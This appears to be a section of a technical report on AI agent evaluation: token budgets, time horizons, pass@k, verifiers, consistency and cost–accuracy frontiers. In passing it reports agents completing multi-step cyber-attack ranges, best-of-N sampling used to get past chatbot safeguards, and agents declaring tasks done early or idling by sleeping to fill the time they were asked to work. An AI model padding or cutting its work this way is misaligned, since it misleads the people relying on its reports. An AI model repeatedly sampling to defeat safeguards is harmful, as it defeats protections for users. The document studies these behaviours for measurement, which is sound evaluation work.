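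Success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI still paid only about $10 on average for a run with the 50M-token cap, and less than $60 for the most expensive one.

AISI and Irregular also looked at the cost per success, which is the cost of all the runs divided by the number that succeed. They expected it to be high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then to fall, and finally to rise again as runs that will never succeed use more tokens. Their results on difficult tasks followed this pattern. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget where this cost is lowest to avoid overspending.

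That point can be well below the budget needed to find out what an agent can do. In the ten-run example, suppose every run stops when it succeeds. With a cap of 1M tokens, the runs use 9.3M in total and two succeed, which is about 4.7M per success. With a cap of 10M, they use 60.3M and six succeed, or about 10M per success. The lower cap uses fewer tokens per success but misses four of the six successes. Retrying with a small budget makes up for that if the runs are repeats of one task, but if each run is a different task, no number of short attempts may be enough to solve those four.

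Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Tokens grew with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also offers a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These numbers grow faster than the fitted range, so they are only a rough guide.

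A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30M tokens.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this attack and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10M to 100M tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no special skill from the person running the agent. With a budget fixed at 10M tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

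Those results were soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company network attack in six of ten attempts and the second range in three of ten. Both ranges are small networks without active defenders, and the attacker already has access at the start, so completing them doesn't show that an agent could break into a well-defended company.

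The evidence for software is weaker. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains from large budgets may not continue on all software tasks. But in Epoch AI's MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model made progress that earlier models could not, using up to a billion tokens.

### Time horizons depend on the budget

The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long they would take a human expert. AISI uses an 80% chance. In February 2026, it estimated that, with a cap of 2.5M tokens per task, the time horizon of the best models on its capture-the-flag tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

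AISI chose that low cap to keep old and new models comparable. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so raising the cap increases the differences between generations. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50M tokens than at 2.5M. That would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

Individual estimates changed even more. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5M tokens to about four hours at 50M tokens. The best models' horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

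The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes an expert only 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5M cap. Two months before publishing the figure, AISI had written that success rates without the cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon. The estimates at 50M are good evidence that the low cap understates the models' capability, but they don't reliably measure by how much.

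Horizons from different laboratories are therefore comparable only at similar budgets. AISI continues an older series while also testing at higher budgets. Its capture-the-flag charts show models from GPT-3.5 Turbo onwards with up to 2.5M tokens and, separately, models since August 2025 with up to 50M.

### When a flat curve isn't a ceiling

An agent may stop long before it reaches the cap. If the four failed runs in the ten-run example had stopped at 3M tokens, the testers would not have learned what those runs could have achieved with more work, even with a 10M cap. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked its task as complete early, and its poor results had little to do with the budget.

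Asking an agent to work longer doesn't reliably improve its score. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for stated lengths of time, with the longest typically 16 times the shortest. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran 12.1 times longer, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 times longer, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times longer. Each agent's score rose on only about a quarter of the tasks.

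Some of the added time was idle. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent explicitly slept after appearing to finish, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work. But stopping early sometimes lowered scores. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% with a requested time of 15 minutes and 100% with one hour. Each agent tried each task only once per requested time, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

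Testers can instead restart an agent that stops. Liu and colleagues resume the session from where it ended until the agent has used its full budget. McFadyen and colleagues reply to each submission by inviting the agent to refine its answer or try a different approach. The resulting curve shows how the agent performs when testers push it to continue. That suits a determined deployer, who would do the same, but it may overstate what a customer gets from an agent that decides for itself when to finish.

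Even with these replies, most of AISI's runs never reached the cap. A safeguard ended a run when another model classified its last three or more submissions as equivalent. When agents received no feedback on correctness, this safeguard ended all the HealthBench runs and 92% of those on SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs used their whole budget, and the curve was still rising. On the other two benchmarks, raising the cap further would have changed very little, because the cap seldom stopped the agent.

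Long runs also exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. AISI's scaffold handled this by compaction, in which the model replaced the earlier part of the record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. If a summary leaves out an important detail, such as a password the agent has found or an approach that has already failed, the agent may waste tokens rediscovering it. A scaffold without compaction may stop when the window is full, and its curve then goes flat even if the model could have made further progress.

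Liu and colleagues tested how well agents keep working under these conditions. They gave four agent systems up to 100M tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where the score can keep improving. Because the problems use different scales, they converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

The agents were compared with a simple baseline of making many independent attempts and keeping the best. If one batch has n attempts and another has m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first batch contains it are n to m. Ten times as many attempts therefore give odds of 10 to 1, which is a gain of exactly 400 Elo points on any problem. Several agents improved faster than this baseline early in a run, but not after the first few compactions. With the largest budgets,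 all four agents were still improving, but on average more slowly than the baseline.

A curve from single long runs can therefore understate how well agents could perform with a large token budget if testers split it among several fresh starts. The slowdown may come partly from poor summaries and partly from the agents running out of new approaches to try, but these results don't separate the two causes.

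### Reading a long run early

Reading the score at 1M tokens from a run with a 10M cap assumes that the agent would have done the same things under a 1M cap. That holds if the agent doesn't know its budget or ignores it. An agent that knows it has only 1M tokens might skip background reading, submit a quick fix and score higher than the 10M run did at that point, or it might rush and score lower.

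Existing evidence suggests that agents differ in how they would respond to a stated budget. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to fill a period of time, Astra adjusted its working time closely to the request and Fable hardly at all, so a stated budget would probably change Astra's behaviour more. But asking agents to fill a period of time isn't the same as telling them about a token limit. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could predict how much of a budget they still needed. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between general ability and budget awareness.

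Agents that know their token limit don't necessarily use it well either. In *Agent in a Bottle*, many runs hit the limit of 5M tokens. When the researchers let such runs continue, some agents improved substantially, which suggests that those agents had planned their token use badly. But most of the agents' shortcomings remained even with the extra tokens.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of telling a coding agent about its token limit. All the agents work under the same enforced limit. One group is told about it, a second is told nothing, and a third gets a neutral sentence of the same length, to control for the effect of adding any instruction at all. The hypothesis is that agents told about the limit will solve at least as many tasks as the others and waste fewer tokens.

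Testers who want to claim something about small budgets can run a similar check on a sample of their own tasks. They would enforce the small cap, tell the agent about it and compare the score with the one read from the long runs. The sample has to be fairly large, since ten runs of each kind are too few to reliably distinguish a score of 20% from one of 50%. If the scores differ, the testers should publish the one from the small-budget runs for that claim and say that the curve describes agents working under the high cap.

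This problem matters less at the high end. The score at 10M tokens comes from runs with a 10M-token limit, so it requires no assumption about how the agent would have behaved under another limit.

### How high the cap should be

McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources of scores on their seven benchmarks, including company announcements, papers and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token budget. Readers cannot place the scores from those 42 sources on a curve of performance against tokens, or tell whether a larger budget would have raised them.

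As the first section mentioned, they want evaluators to report a range of budgets and match them across generations of models. They also want evaluators to show, where possible, whether a gain came from reach, reliability or efficiency. In the ten-run example, a report following this advice would give the scores at 1M, 5M and 10M tokens, the slope at the cap, the number of runs and why each failed run ended.

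AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its evaluations, above which more tokens don't enable a model to solve new tasks. A low score at this budget is better evidence of low ability than a low score at a smaller one. The average score could still rise with a larger budget, because the model might become more reliable on tasks it can already solve.

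Testers can identify this budget only by going past it. AISI would like to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, but lists whether this is possible as an open question. The figure will probably also change with newer models. On FrontierMath, the newer models kept improving at budgets where the oldest had stopped. The newest model in AISI's curves dates from April 2026, so a minimum set with those models may already be too low for current ones, and testers need to check it again with each new model.

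In some evaluations, performance will not plateau at any token budget the testers can afford. The testers can still publish the curve and label its last point as a lower bound on what the agent can do. Estimating what an attacker could do with a larger budget takes further assumptions, which a later section covers.

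## Reporting repeated attempts

Testers can spend a token budget on one long run or on several separate attempts at the same task. With several attempts, the published score also depends on how the testers combine the results. If an agent fixes a bug in 3 of 10 attempts, they could correctly report 30% (the share of attempts that succeeded), 53% (the chance that at least one of two attempts picked at random from the ten succeeded) or 7% (the chance that both did).

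### Three scores from ten attempts

Pass@k, introduced in the first section, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations, introduced pass^k for work that has to go right every time. An airline can't easily take back a wrong refund, whereas a programmer can discard bad fixes and keep a good one.

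Testers estimate both from n attempts at a task, of which c succeed. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The pass@k formula, which *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) credits to Chen and colleagues (2021), is 1 minus the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. The pass^k formula is the share of groups that contain only successes. With 10 attempts (n) and 3 successes (c), there are 45 possible pairs of attempts, of which 21 contain only failures and 3 contain only successes.

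| Score | Calculation | Value | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 3/10 | 30% | What a user gets from one attempt |
| pass@2 | 1 − 21/45 | 53% | What a user gets from two attempts if they can tell which one worked |
| pass^2 | 3/45 | 7% | How often the agent does the same job correctly twice in a row |

Treating the observed 30% as the true success rate gives biased estimates of 1 − 0.7² = 51% for pass@2 and 0.3² = 9% for pass^2. On average, this method underestimates pass@k, an error that Tang and colleagues corrected, and overestimates pass^k.

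Testers should apply the formulas to each task and then average the results, because the average success rate alone doesn't determine pass@2 or pass^2. For example, an agent that solves half the tasks every time and an agent that solves every task half the time both have an average success rate of 50%. The first has a pass@2 and a pass^2 of 50%, while the second has a pass@2 of 75% and a pass^2 of 25%.

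The number of attempts, n, should be well above k. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The formula is right on average, but with ten attempts it can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so the result for a single task is nearly useless. Averaging over many tasks and making more attempts both help. *One Success Isn't Reliability* made 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks.

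Error estimates can also mislead. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a task's estimated standard error is zero when all attempts succeed or all fail. That doesn't prove the agent will always succeed or always fail. A later section covers what testers can conclude from zero successes.

Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that repeated runs can share hidden conditions, such as a prompt template or the state of a cache. Suppose an agent needs a download server that is down every other day, and succeeds 60% of the time when the server is up. Its average success rate is 30%. For two attempts on randomly chosen days, pass@2 is 51% and pass^2 is 9%. For two attempts on the same day, they are 42% and 18%, because the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Testers who make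 all ten attempts in one afternoon would see only one of the two conditions, and their estimates would be far off either way.

### Someone has to recognise the right answer

A user who can't tell which of two attempts worked has to pick one at random, which gives the same 30% chance of a correct fix as a single attempt. To find out what users get, testers need to measure how often the chosen answer is right. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) calls this best-of-N accuracy and uses it to judge verifiers.

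A verifier is any check on an answer, such as a set of software tests, a program that checks proofs or another model. Suppose a firm's tests accept every correct fix but also 10% of wrong ones. If the agent fixes a bug correctly on 30% of its attempts, another 7% of attempts are wrong fixes that pass. If the firm retries until something passes, the fix is correct with probability 0.30/0.37, or 81%. More attempts can't raise that figure. For a harder bug that the agent solves only 3% of the time, the probability is 24%.

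Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with much more thorough hidden tests. Weaker models were more likely to write wrong programs that passed the original tests. Some couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

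The researchers also penalized mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong program that passed the tests lost up to 8. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though making more attempts carried no penalty. Early attempts solve the easy problems, so later ones go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. For some models, false positives increased slowly and the best number of attempts was much higher, especially when the penalty was small.

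All three researchers had worked on *AI Agents That Matter*, and they acknowledged that these results weakened its case for raising accuracy by retrying. But the limit doesn't apply to verifiers that never accept a wrong answer, such as proof checkers. The experiments also covered only short programs, and a minority of problems with poor tests caused much of the effect.

Later work has mostly supported the argument. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between low accuracy and false positives on extended versions of both problem sets and on a third, CodeContests. Its model also allows for errors shared by several attempts or checks, and the paper tests this model on software agents using results from 175 SWE-bench submissions. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that had passed a verifier. The more attempts a model had needed, the more often the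 passing answer was wrong, and models acting as judges underestimated the problem. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) gives a method for putting error bands around the whole curve of how often the verifier's choice is right as the number of answers grows. For a buyer with an imperfect verifier, that curve is more useful than pass@k.

A benchmark's marker can also accept wrong answers. If it accepts 1% of them, an agent that can't solve a task still has about a 10% chance of getting credit for it within ten attempts, and a 63% chance within 100. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this on Humanity's Last Exam, where a model marks the answers. Based on the judgments of two stronger models, the marker had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, which would add at most about half a percentage point to the score over ten attempts. Testers who report pass@k for a large k should run the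 same check.

### Answering again during a run

Agents can also retry without starting over. In AISI's experiment, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in a single run. In half of the runs, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, which is known as oracle feedback, and the run ended at the first correct answer. In the other half, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved.

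The table shows how much the success rate rose, in percentage points, when any correct answer in the run counted instead of only the first. HealthBench gives partial credit, so for this comparison a score above the median counted as a success.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Answers needed for 90% of the gain, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 and 3 |
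| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 and 13 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 and 5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 and 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 and 3 |

Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. It nearly tripled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. Agents had no tools there and mostly submitted many short answers, so some of the gain probably came from guessing, even though McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent this. Someone with a new research question has no oracle to reject wrong guesses. Feedback is more realistic where the agent's environment provides it, as when an agent trying to break into a computer can usually see whether it got in.

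Many users couldn't get the full gain without feedback either. AISI counted a run as solved even if the agent later replaced its correct answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first answer removes the whole gain, which is 5.3 to 12.7 points depending on the benchmark.

AISI also tried counting only the first or only the last answer in the runs without feedback. It gives no figures, but reports that success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where agents often found a good answer and then made it worse. AISI reports no drop on SWE-Bench Pro because agents kept their correct answers, but this can only apply to last-answer scoring, since success there rose by 12.7 points after the first answer. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so the realistic score is probably between the original and reduced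 scores.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short ones at the same total budget. On TerminalBench, for instance, the agent got either one run of 10M tokens or ten runs of 1M each. The scores in the table are averages over six models at each benchmark's full budget. The last column gives the approximate total budget at which ten short runs began to do better than one long run.

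| Benchmark | Total budget | One long run | Ten short runs | Difference, in points | Ten runs ahead from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10M | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9M–10M |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10M | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23M–30M |
| HealthBench | 10M | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 |

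Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the agent only answers a question. On the other three, the agent has to explore files or run programs first, and a short run may end before it can solve anything. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding, from the previous section, that long runs fell behind fresh starts only at larger budgets.

The score for ten short runs is a pass@10, so only a user who can recognise the successful run would get the full benefit. The HealthBench gain may also come partly from noisy marking. When McFadyen and colleagues compared the marker with two stronger models, it marked 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low, on a scale where full marks are 1. They argue that these errors cancel out. They would in an average, but pass@10 needs only one success, so a single mark that is too high can turn ten failures into a success.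 The errors tended to recur on the same questions, which limits the effect but probably doesn't eliminate it.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs, though the trend was weak on SWE-Bench Pro and each trend is based on only six models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. With only 12 tasks, that could be chance, but Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern on TerminalBench. Testers could therefore underestimate the newest models if they always split the budget, or older models if they never do, so they should try both approaches if they have the resources.

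### Hundreds of attempts

According to Stroebl and colleagues, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the share of tasks with at least one correct answer rises predictably as the number of attempts increases by several orders of magnitude. The share of unsolved tasks can follow a power law, falling by roughly the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts.

The power law appears when results are averaged over tasks of different difficulty. For a single task that an agent solves in 10% of attempts, the chance that it is still unsolved falls exponentially, from 35% after 10 attempts to 0.003% after 100. Across many tasks, the agent solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are increasingly hard and progress slows.

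Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the law in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If testers know the unsolved share after n attempts, the share after a larger number N is approximately

unsolved(N) = unsolved(n) × (n/N)^α

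The exponent α is small when many tasks have success rates close to zero. If 40% of tasks are unsolved after 10 attempts, the formula predicts that 4% will be unsolved after 1,000 attempts if α is 0.5, and 10% if α is 0.3.

Feng and colleagues studied attempts to get past chatbots' safeguards, not agents doing tasks. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of about 2 percentage points. They also found that a method with a lower success rate on one attempt can overtake another as attempts increase, in one case by the fifteenth attempt. A ranking by pass@1 may therefore not hold for someone who can retry many times.

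The prediction depends mostly on the tasks with the lowest success rates, which are the hardest to measure. An agent that solves a task 1% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time, and those results look the same as if it could never solve the task. A beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, so the formula predicts that the agent will eventually solve everything. But an agent without a tool it needs for some tasks may never solve them, and the real curve would then flatten below 100%.

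Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values apply only to the data and set-up that produced them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* adds that pass@k does not bound what a model could do after more training. The law also describes only whether a right answer exists among the attempts, a point *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* makes about both Brown and colleagues' work and a later analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues (2025). If an imperfect verifier chooses the answer, accuracy can level off while pass@k keeps rising. Testers should therefore label a score as an extrapolation if it covers more attempts than they made, and give the fitted exponent with its uncertainty.

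### Consistency across runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reports should include consistency as well as accuracy. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fixes a bug in 3 of 10 attempts scores 0.16. Its consistency on a benchmark is the average over the benchmark's tasks.

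If an agent always fails on the same tasks, a firm can give those tasks to people. If its failures are unpredictable, someone has to check all of its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks. One was the 165-task validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as web research. The other was 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*, leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Token use also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA.

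This seems to conflict with AISI's finding, described in the previous section, that newer models are more reliable on most benchmarks. But AISI measured how often a model succeeds on tasks it has solved at least twice, while the consistency formula also gives a high score to a model that always fails. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time has improved, yet its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. This may explain some of the apparent lack of progress, and it is a good reason to publish consistency only alongside accuracy.

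The number of runs also affects the consistency score. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task has a true consistency of 0, but its expected score with five runs per task is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and chance often makes the split more uneven. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between evaluations with the same number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark. They also used the least random model setting where available, which they note may make agents look more reliable than they would be in practice.

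The simplest solution is to publish the number of successes and attempts for every task. Anyone can then calculate pass@k, pass^k and consistency. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a group of Princeton researchers draw on the same research to urge NIST, the US standards agency, to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to ask for the variation between runs on each task.

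### What to state about the attempts

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run, and rarely state the number of runs. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, 28 didn't give the number of answers allowed per run and 34 didn't give the number of runs per task.

For the agent that fixed a bug in 3 of 10 attempts, a report could give these details:

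| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempts | n = 10 per task; scores for k = 1 and k = 2 |
| Independence | Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the code, with no notes from earlier attempts; testers spread the attempts over five days |
| Selection rule | For pass@2, a task counts as solved if either attempt passes the hidden tests |
| Feedback | The agent can run the project's own tests, but doesn't learn the result of the hidden ones |
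| Answers per attempt | One |
| Budget | 1 million tokens per attempt; 2 million in total for pass@2 |

If the selection rule relies on hidden tests, the report should also give the accuracy with a verifier that users would have, such as the project's own tests. The total budget for pass@2 is 2 million tokens because a user would make only two attempts. The testers used 10 million per task only to estimate the score more precisely. A fair comparison is a single run with a limit of 2 million tokens.

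## Drawing and reading a cost–accuracy frontier

Testers can plot several agents on one chart, with the average cost per task on one axis and the share of tasks solved on the other. A buyer can rule out any agent if a cheaper one solves at least as many tasks.

### Dominance, the frontier and the hull

One agent dominates another if it costs no more, scores no lower, and is either cheaper or more accurate. The cost–accuracy frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, is the set of agents that no other agent dominates. The four agents below are invented.

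| Agent | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost of each extra solved task, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 40% | |
| B | $0.50 | 55% | $2.67 |
| C | $1.00 | 58% | $16.67 |
| D | $2.00 | 70% | $8.33 |

All four are on the frontier, since each more expensive one solves more tasks. But C is a poor buy, because a firm could solve more tasks for the same average cost by sending each task to B or D at random, with a one-in-three chance of D. On average that costs ⅔ × $0.50 + ⅓ × $2.00 = $1.00 per task and solves ⅔ × 55% + ⅓ × 70% = 60% of them, compared with 58% for C.

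The convex hull is the upper edge of what such mixing can achieve. It runs in straight lines from A to B to D, and C lies 2 points below it. The last column of the table also shows that C is not on the hull. Along a hull, each extra solved task costs more than the one before, but here the cost jumps to $16.67 at C and then falls to $8.33 at D.

The hull also shows which agent is best for a firm, depending on how much the firm values a solved task. If a solved task is worth V dollars, the firm's average net gain per task is V × accuracy − cost. A is the best choice when V is between $0.25 and $2.67, B when V is between $2.67 and $10, and D when V is above $10. C isn't the best choice at any value of V.

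The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* adds a point to the hull at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a firm can always choose not to use an agent. Without that point, the cheapest agent is always on the frontier, however bad it is. Suppose we replace A with an agent that costs $0.10 and solves 5% of tasks. No other agent dominates it, but a firm that gave a fifth of its tasks to B and left the rest undone would spend the same and solve 11%.

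Mixing only makes sense for someone who has many tasks and cares about the average. A firm with a hard limit of $1.00 per task can't send any tasks to D, so C is its best option. A chart should therefore mark every agent that no other agent dominates and draw the hull as a separate line.

If the firm can tell when B has failed, it can do better than random mixing by running B first and passing only the failures to D. This costs about $0.50 + 0.45 × $2.00 = $1.40 per task, or somewhat more if the failed tasks are harder than average. It solves at least 70% of tasks, so it dominates using D alone.

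### Simple baselines on HumanEval

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues drew such a frontier for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Agents could run a few example tests for each problem before submitting a program, which was then scored on separate tests. The researchers reran three published agents. LDB steps through a failed program to find the bug, Reflexion has the model explain why its program failed before it tries again, and LATS searches through alternative programs.

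They compared these agents with much simpler methods. "Retry" calls the model up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves up through GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B to GPT-4 while the programs keep failing.

The table gives averages over five runs of the whole benchmark at April 2024 prices, with the lowest and highest accuracy in brackets. The last column is calculated from the averages for all 13 agents in the experiment.

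| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of 164 problems | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 | On the hull |
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 | On the hull |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 | On the frontier, below the hull |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 | On the hull |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 | Warming dominates it |
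| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 | Warming dominates it |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 | On the hull, by 0.1 points |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 | Warming dominates it |

LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. LDB with GPT-4 had the highest average accuracy, but it solved only a sixth of a problem more than warming on average and cost 2.6 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best complex agent.

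A single GPT-4 attempt, which cost $1.93, is a real example of an agent below the hull. For the same cost, sending 76% of the problems to the warming agent and the rest to the escalation agent would have solved more of them, about 91.2%.

Escalation did worse than a single GPT-4 attempt even though it could fall back on GPT-4. The cheaper models sometimes wrote incorrect programs that passed the example tests, so escalation stopped too soon. When Kapoor and colleagues repeated the experiment with older versions of the OpenAI models, the complex agents again did no better than the simple ones. This time, however, escalation dominated the single GPT-4 attempt, with 87.6% accuracy for $0.42 against 86.5% for $2.94.

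This table is a poor guide for choosing an agent today because it covers old models on easy problems. But the experiment showed why elaborate agents need to be compared with plain retries. Developers had credited their agents' accuracy to planning, reflection and debugging, yet Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared such an agent with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval. They left open whether the complex techniques help on harder work such as SWE-bench.

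### Tuning for cost and accuracy together

A developer can also use the frontier while designing an agent. Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They scored an agent by whether it retrieved all the articles it needed.

Kapoor and colleagues started from DSPy, software that picks worked examples to put in an agent's prompt. The examples can raise accuracy, but they lengthen the prompt, which adds to the developer's cost on every question. The team's "joint optimisation" searched for prompts that were both accurate and short by varying the temperature, the number and choice of examples, and whether to include formatting instructions. The table shows averages over five runs on 200 questions, with the cost per 100 questions at May 2024 prices.

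| Design | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 43.6%, 9.5¢ | 44.8%, 19.4¢ |
| Formatting instructions only | 37.7%, 7.1¢ | 52.7%, 11.1¢ |
| DSPy, few-shot | 47.0%, 38.4¢ | 62.2%, 66.1¢ |
| DSPy, random search | 49.5%, 37.6¢ | 61.7%, 64.3¢ |
| Joint optimisation | 50.9%, 17.4¢ | 60.1%, 37.4¢ |

Kapoor and colleagues report a cost saving of 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama, at similar accuracy. With GPT-3.5, the jointly optimised design dominates both DSPy designs. With Llama, it scored about 2 points lower than the better of them. On these averages, the Llama result is a trade-off between cost and accuracy, although the 2-point difference may be noise with only 200 questions.

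The search also costs money. With GPT-3.5 it cost $2.71, compared with 3 cents for the few-shot design. The total for n questions is

total cost = tuning cost + n × cost per question

For 100 questions, the few-shot design costs $0.41 in total and the jointly optimised design costs $2.89 but is more accurate, so neither dominates the other. For 10,000 questions, the few-shot design costs $38.43 and the jointly optimised design costs $20.11, so the jointly optimised design is both cheaper and more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues put the break-even point at 1,350 questions for both models. Anyone plotting a frontier that includes tuning costs has to state how many tasks those costs are spread over.

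### HAL's nine frontiers

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), published at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, extended this approach to 9 models and 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs used a shared testing system that recorded tokens and costs automatically, and the paper draws a frontier for each benchmark using prices from September 2025.

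Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o4-mini (with low reasoning) were each on four. DeepSeek R1 was on none, and Claude Opus 4.1 was on one of the eight it was tested on. On average, less than a third of the models tested were on a given frontier, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark.

Gemini cost $0.10 per million input tokens, against $15 for Opus 4.1. An agent that cheap can be on the hull with a modest score, so Gemini's seven appearances there don't mean that it solved the most tasks. It is a good choice for someone who gains little from each solved task.

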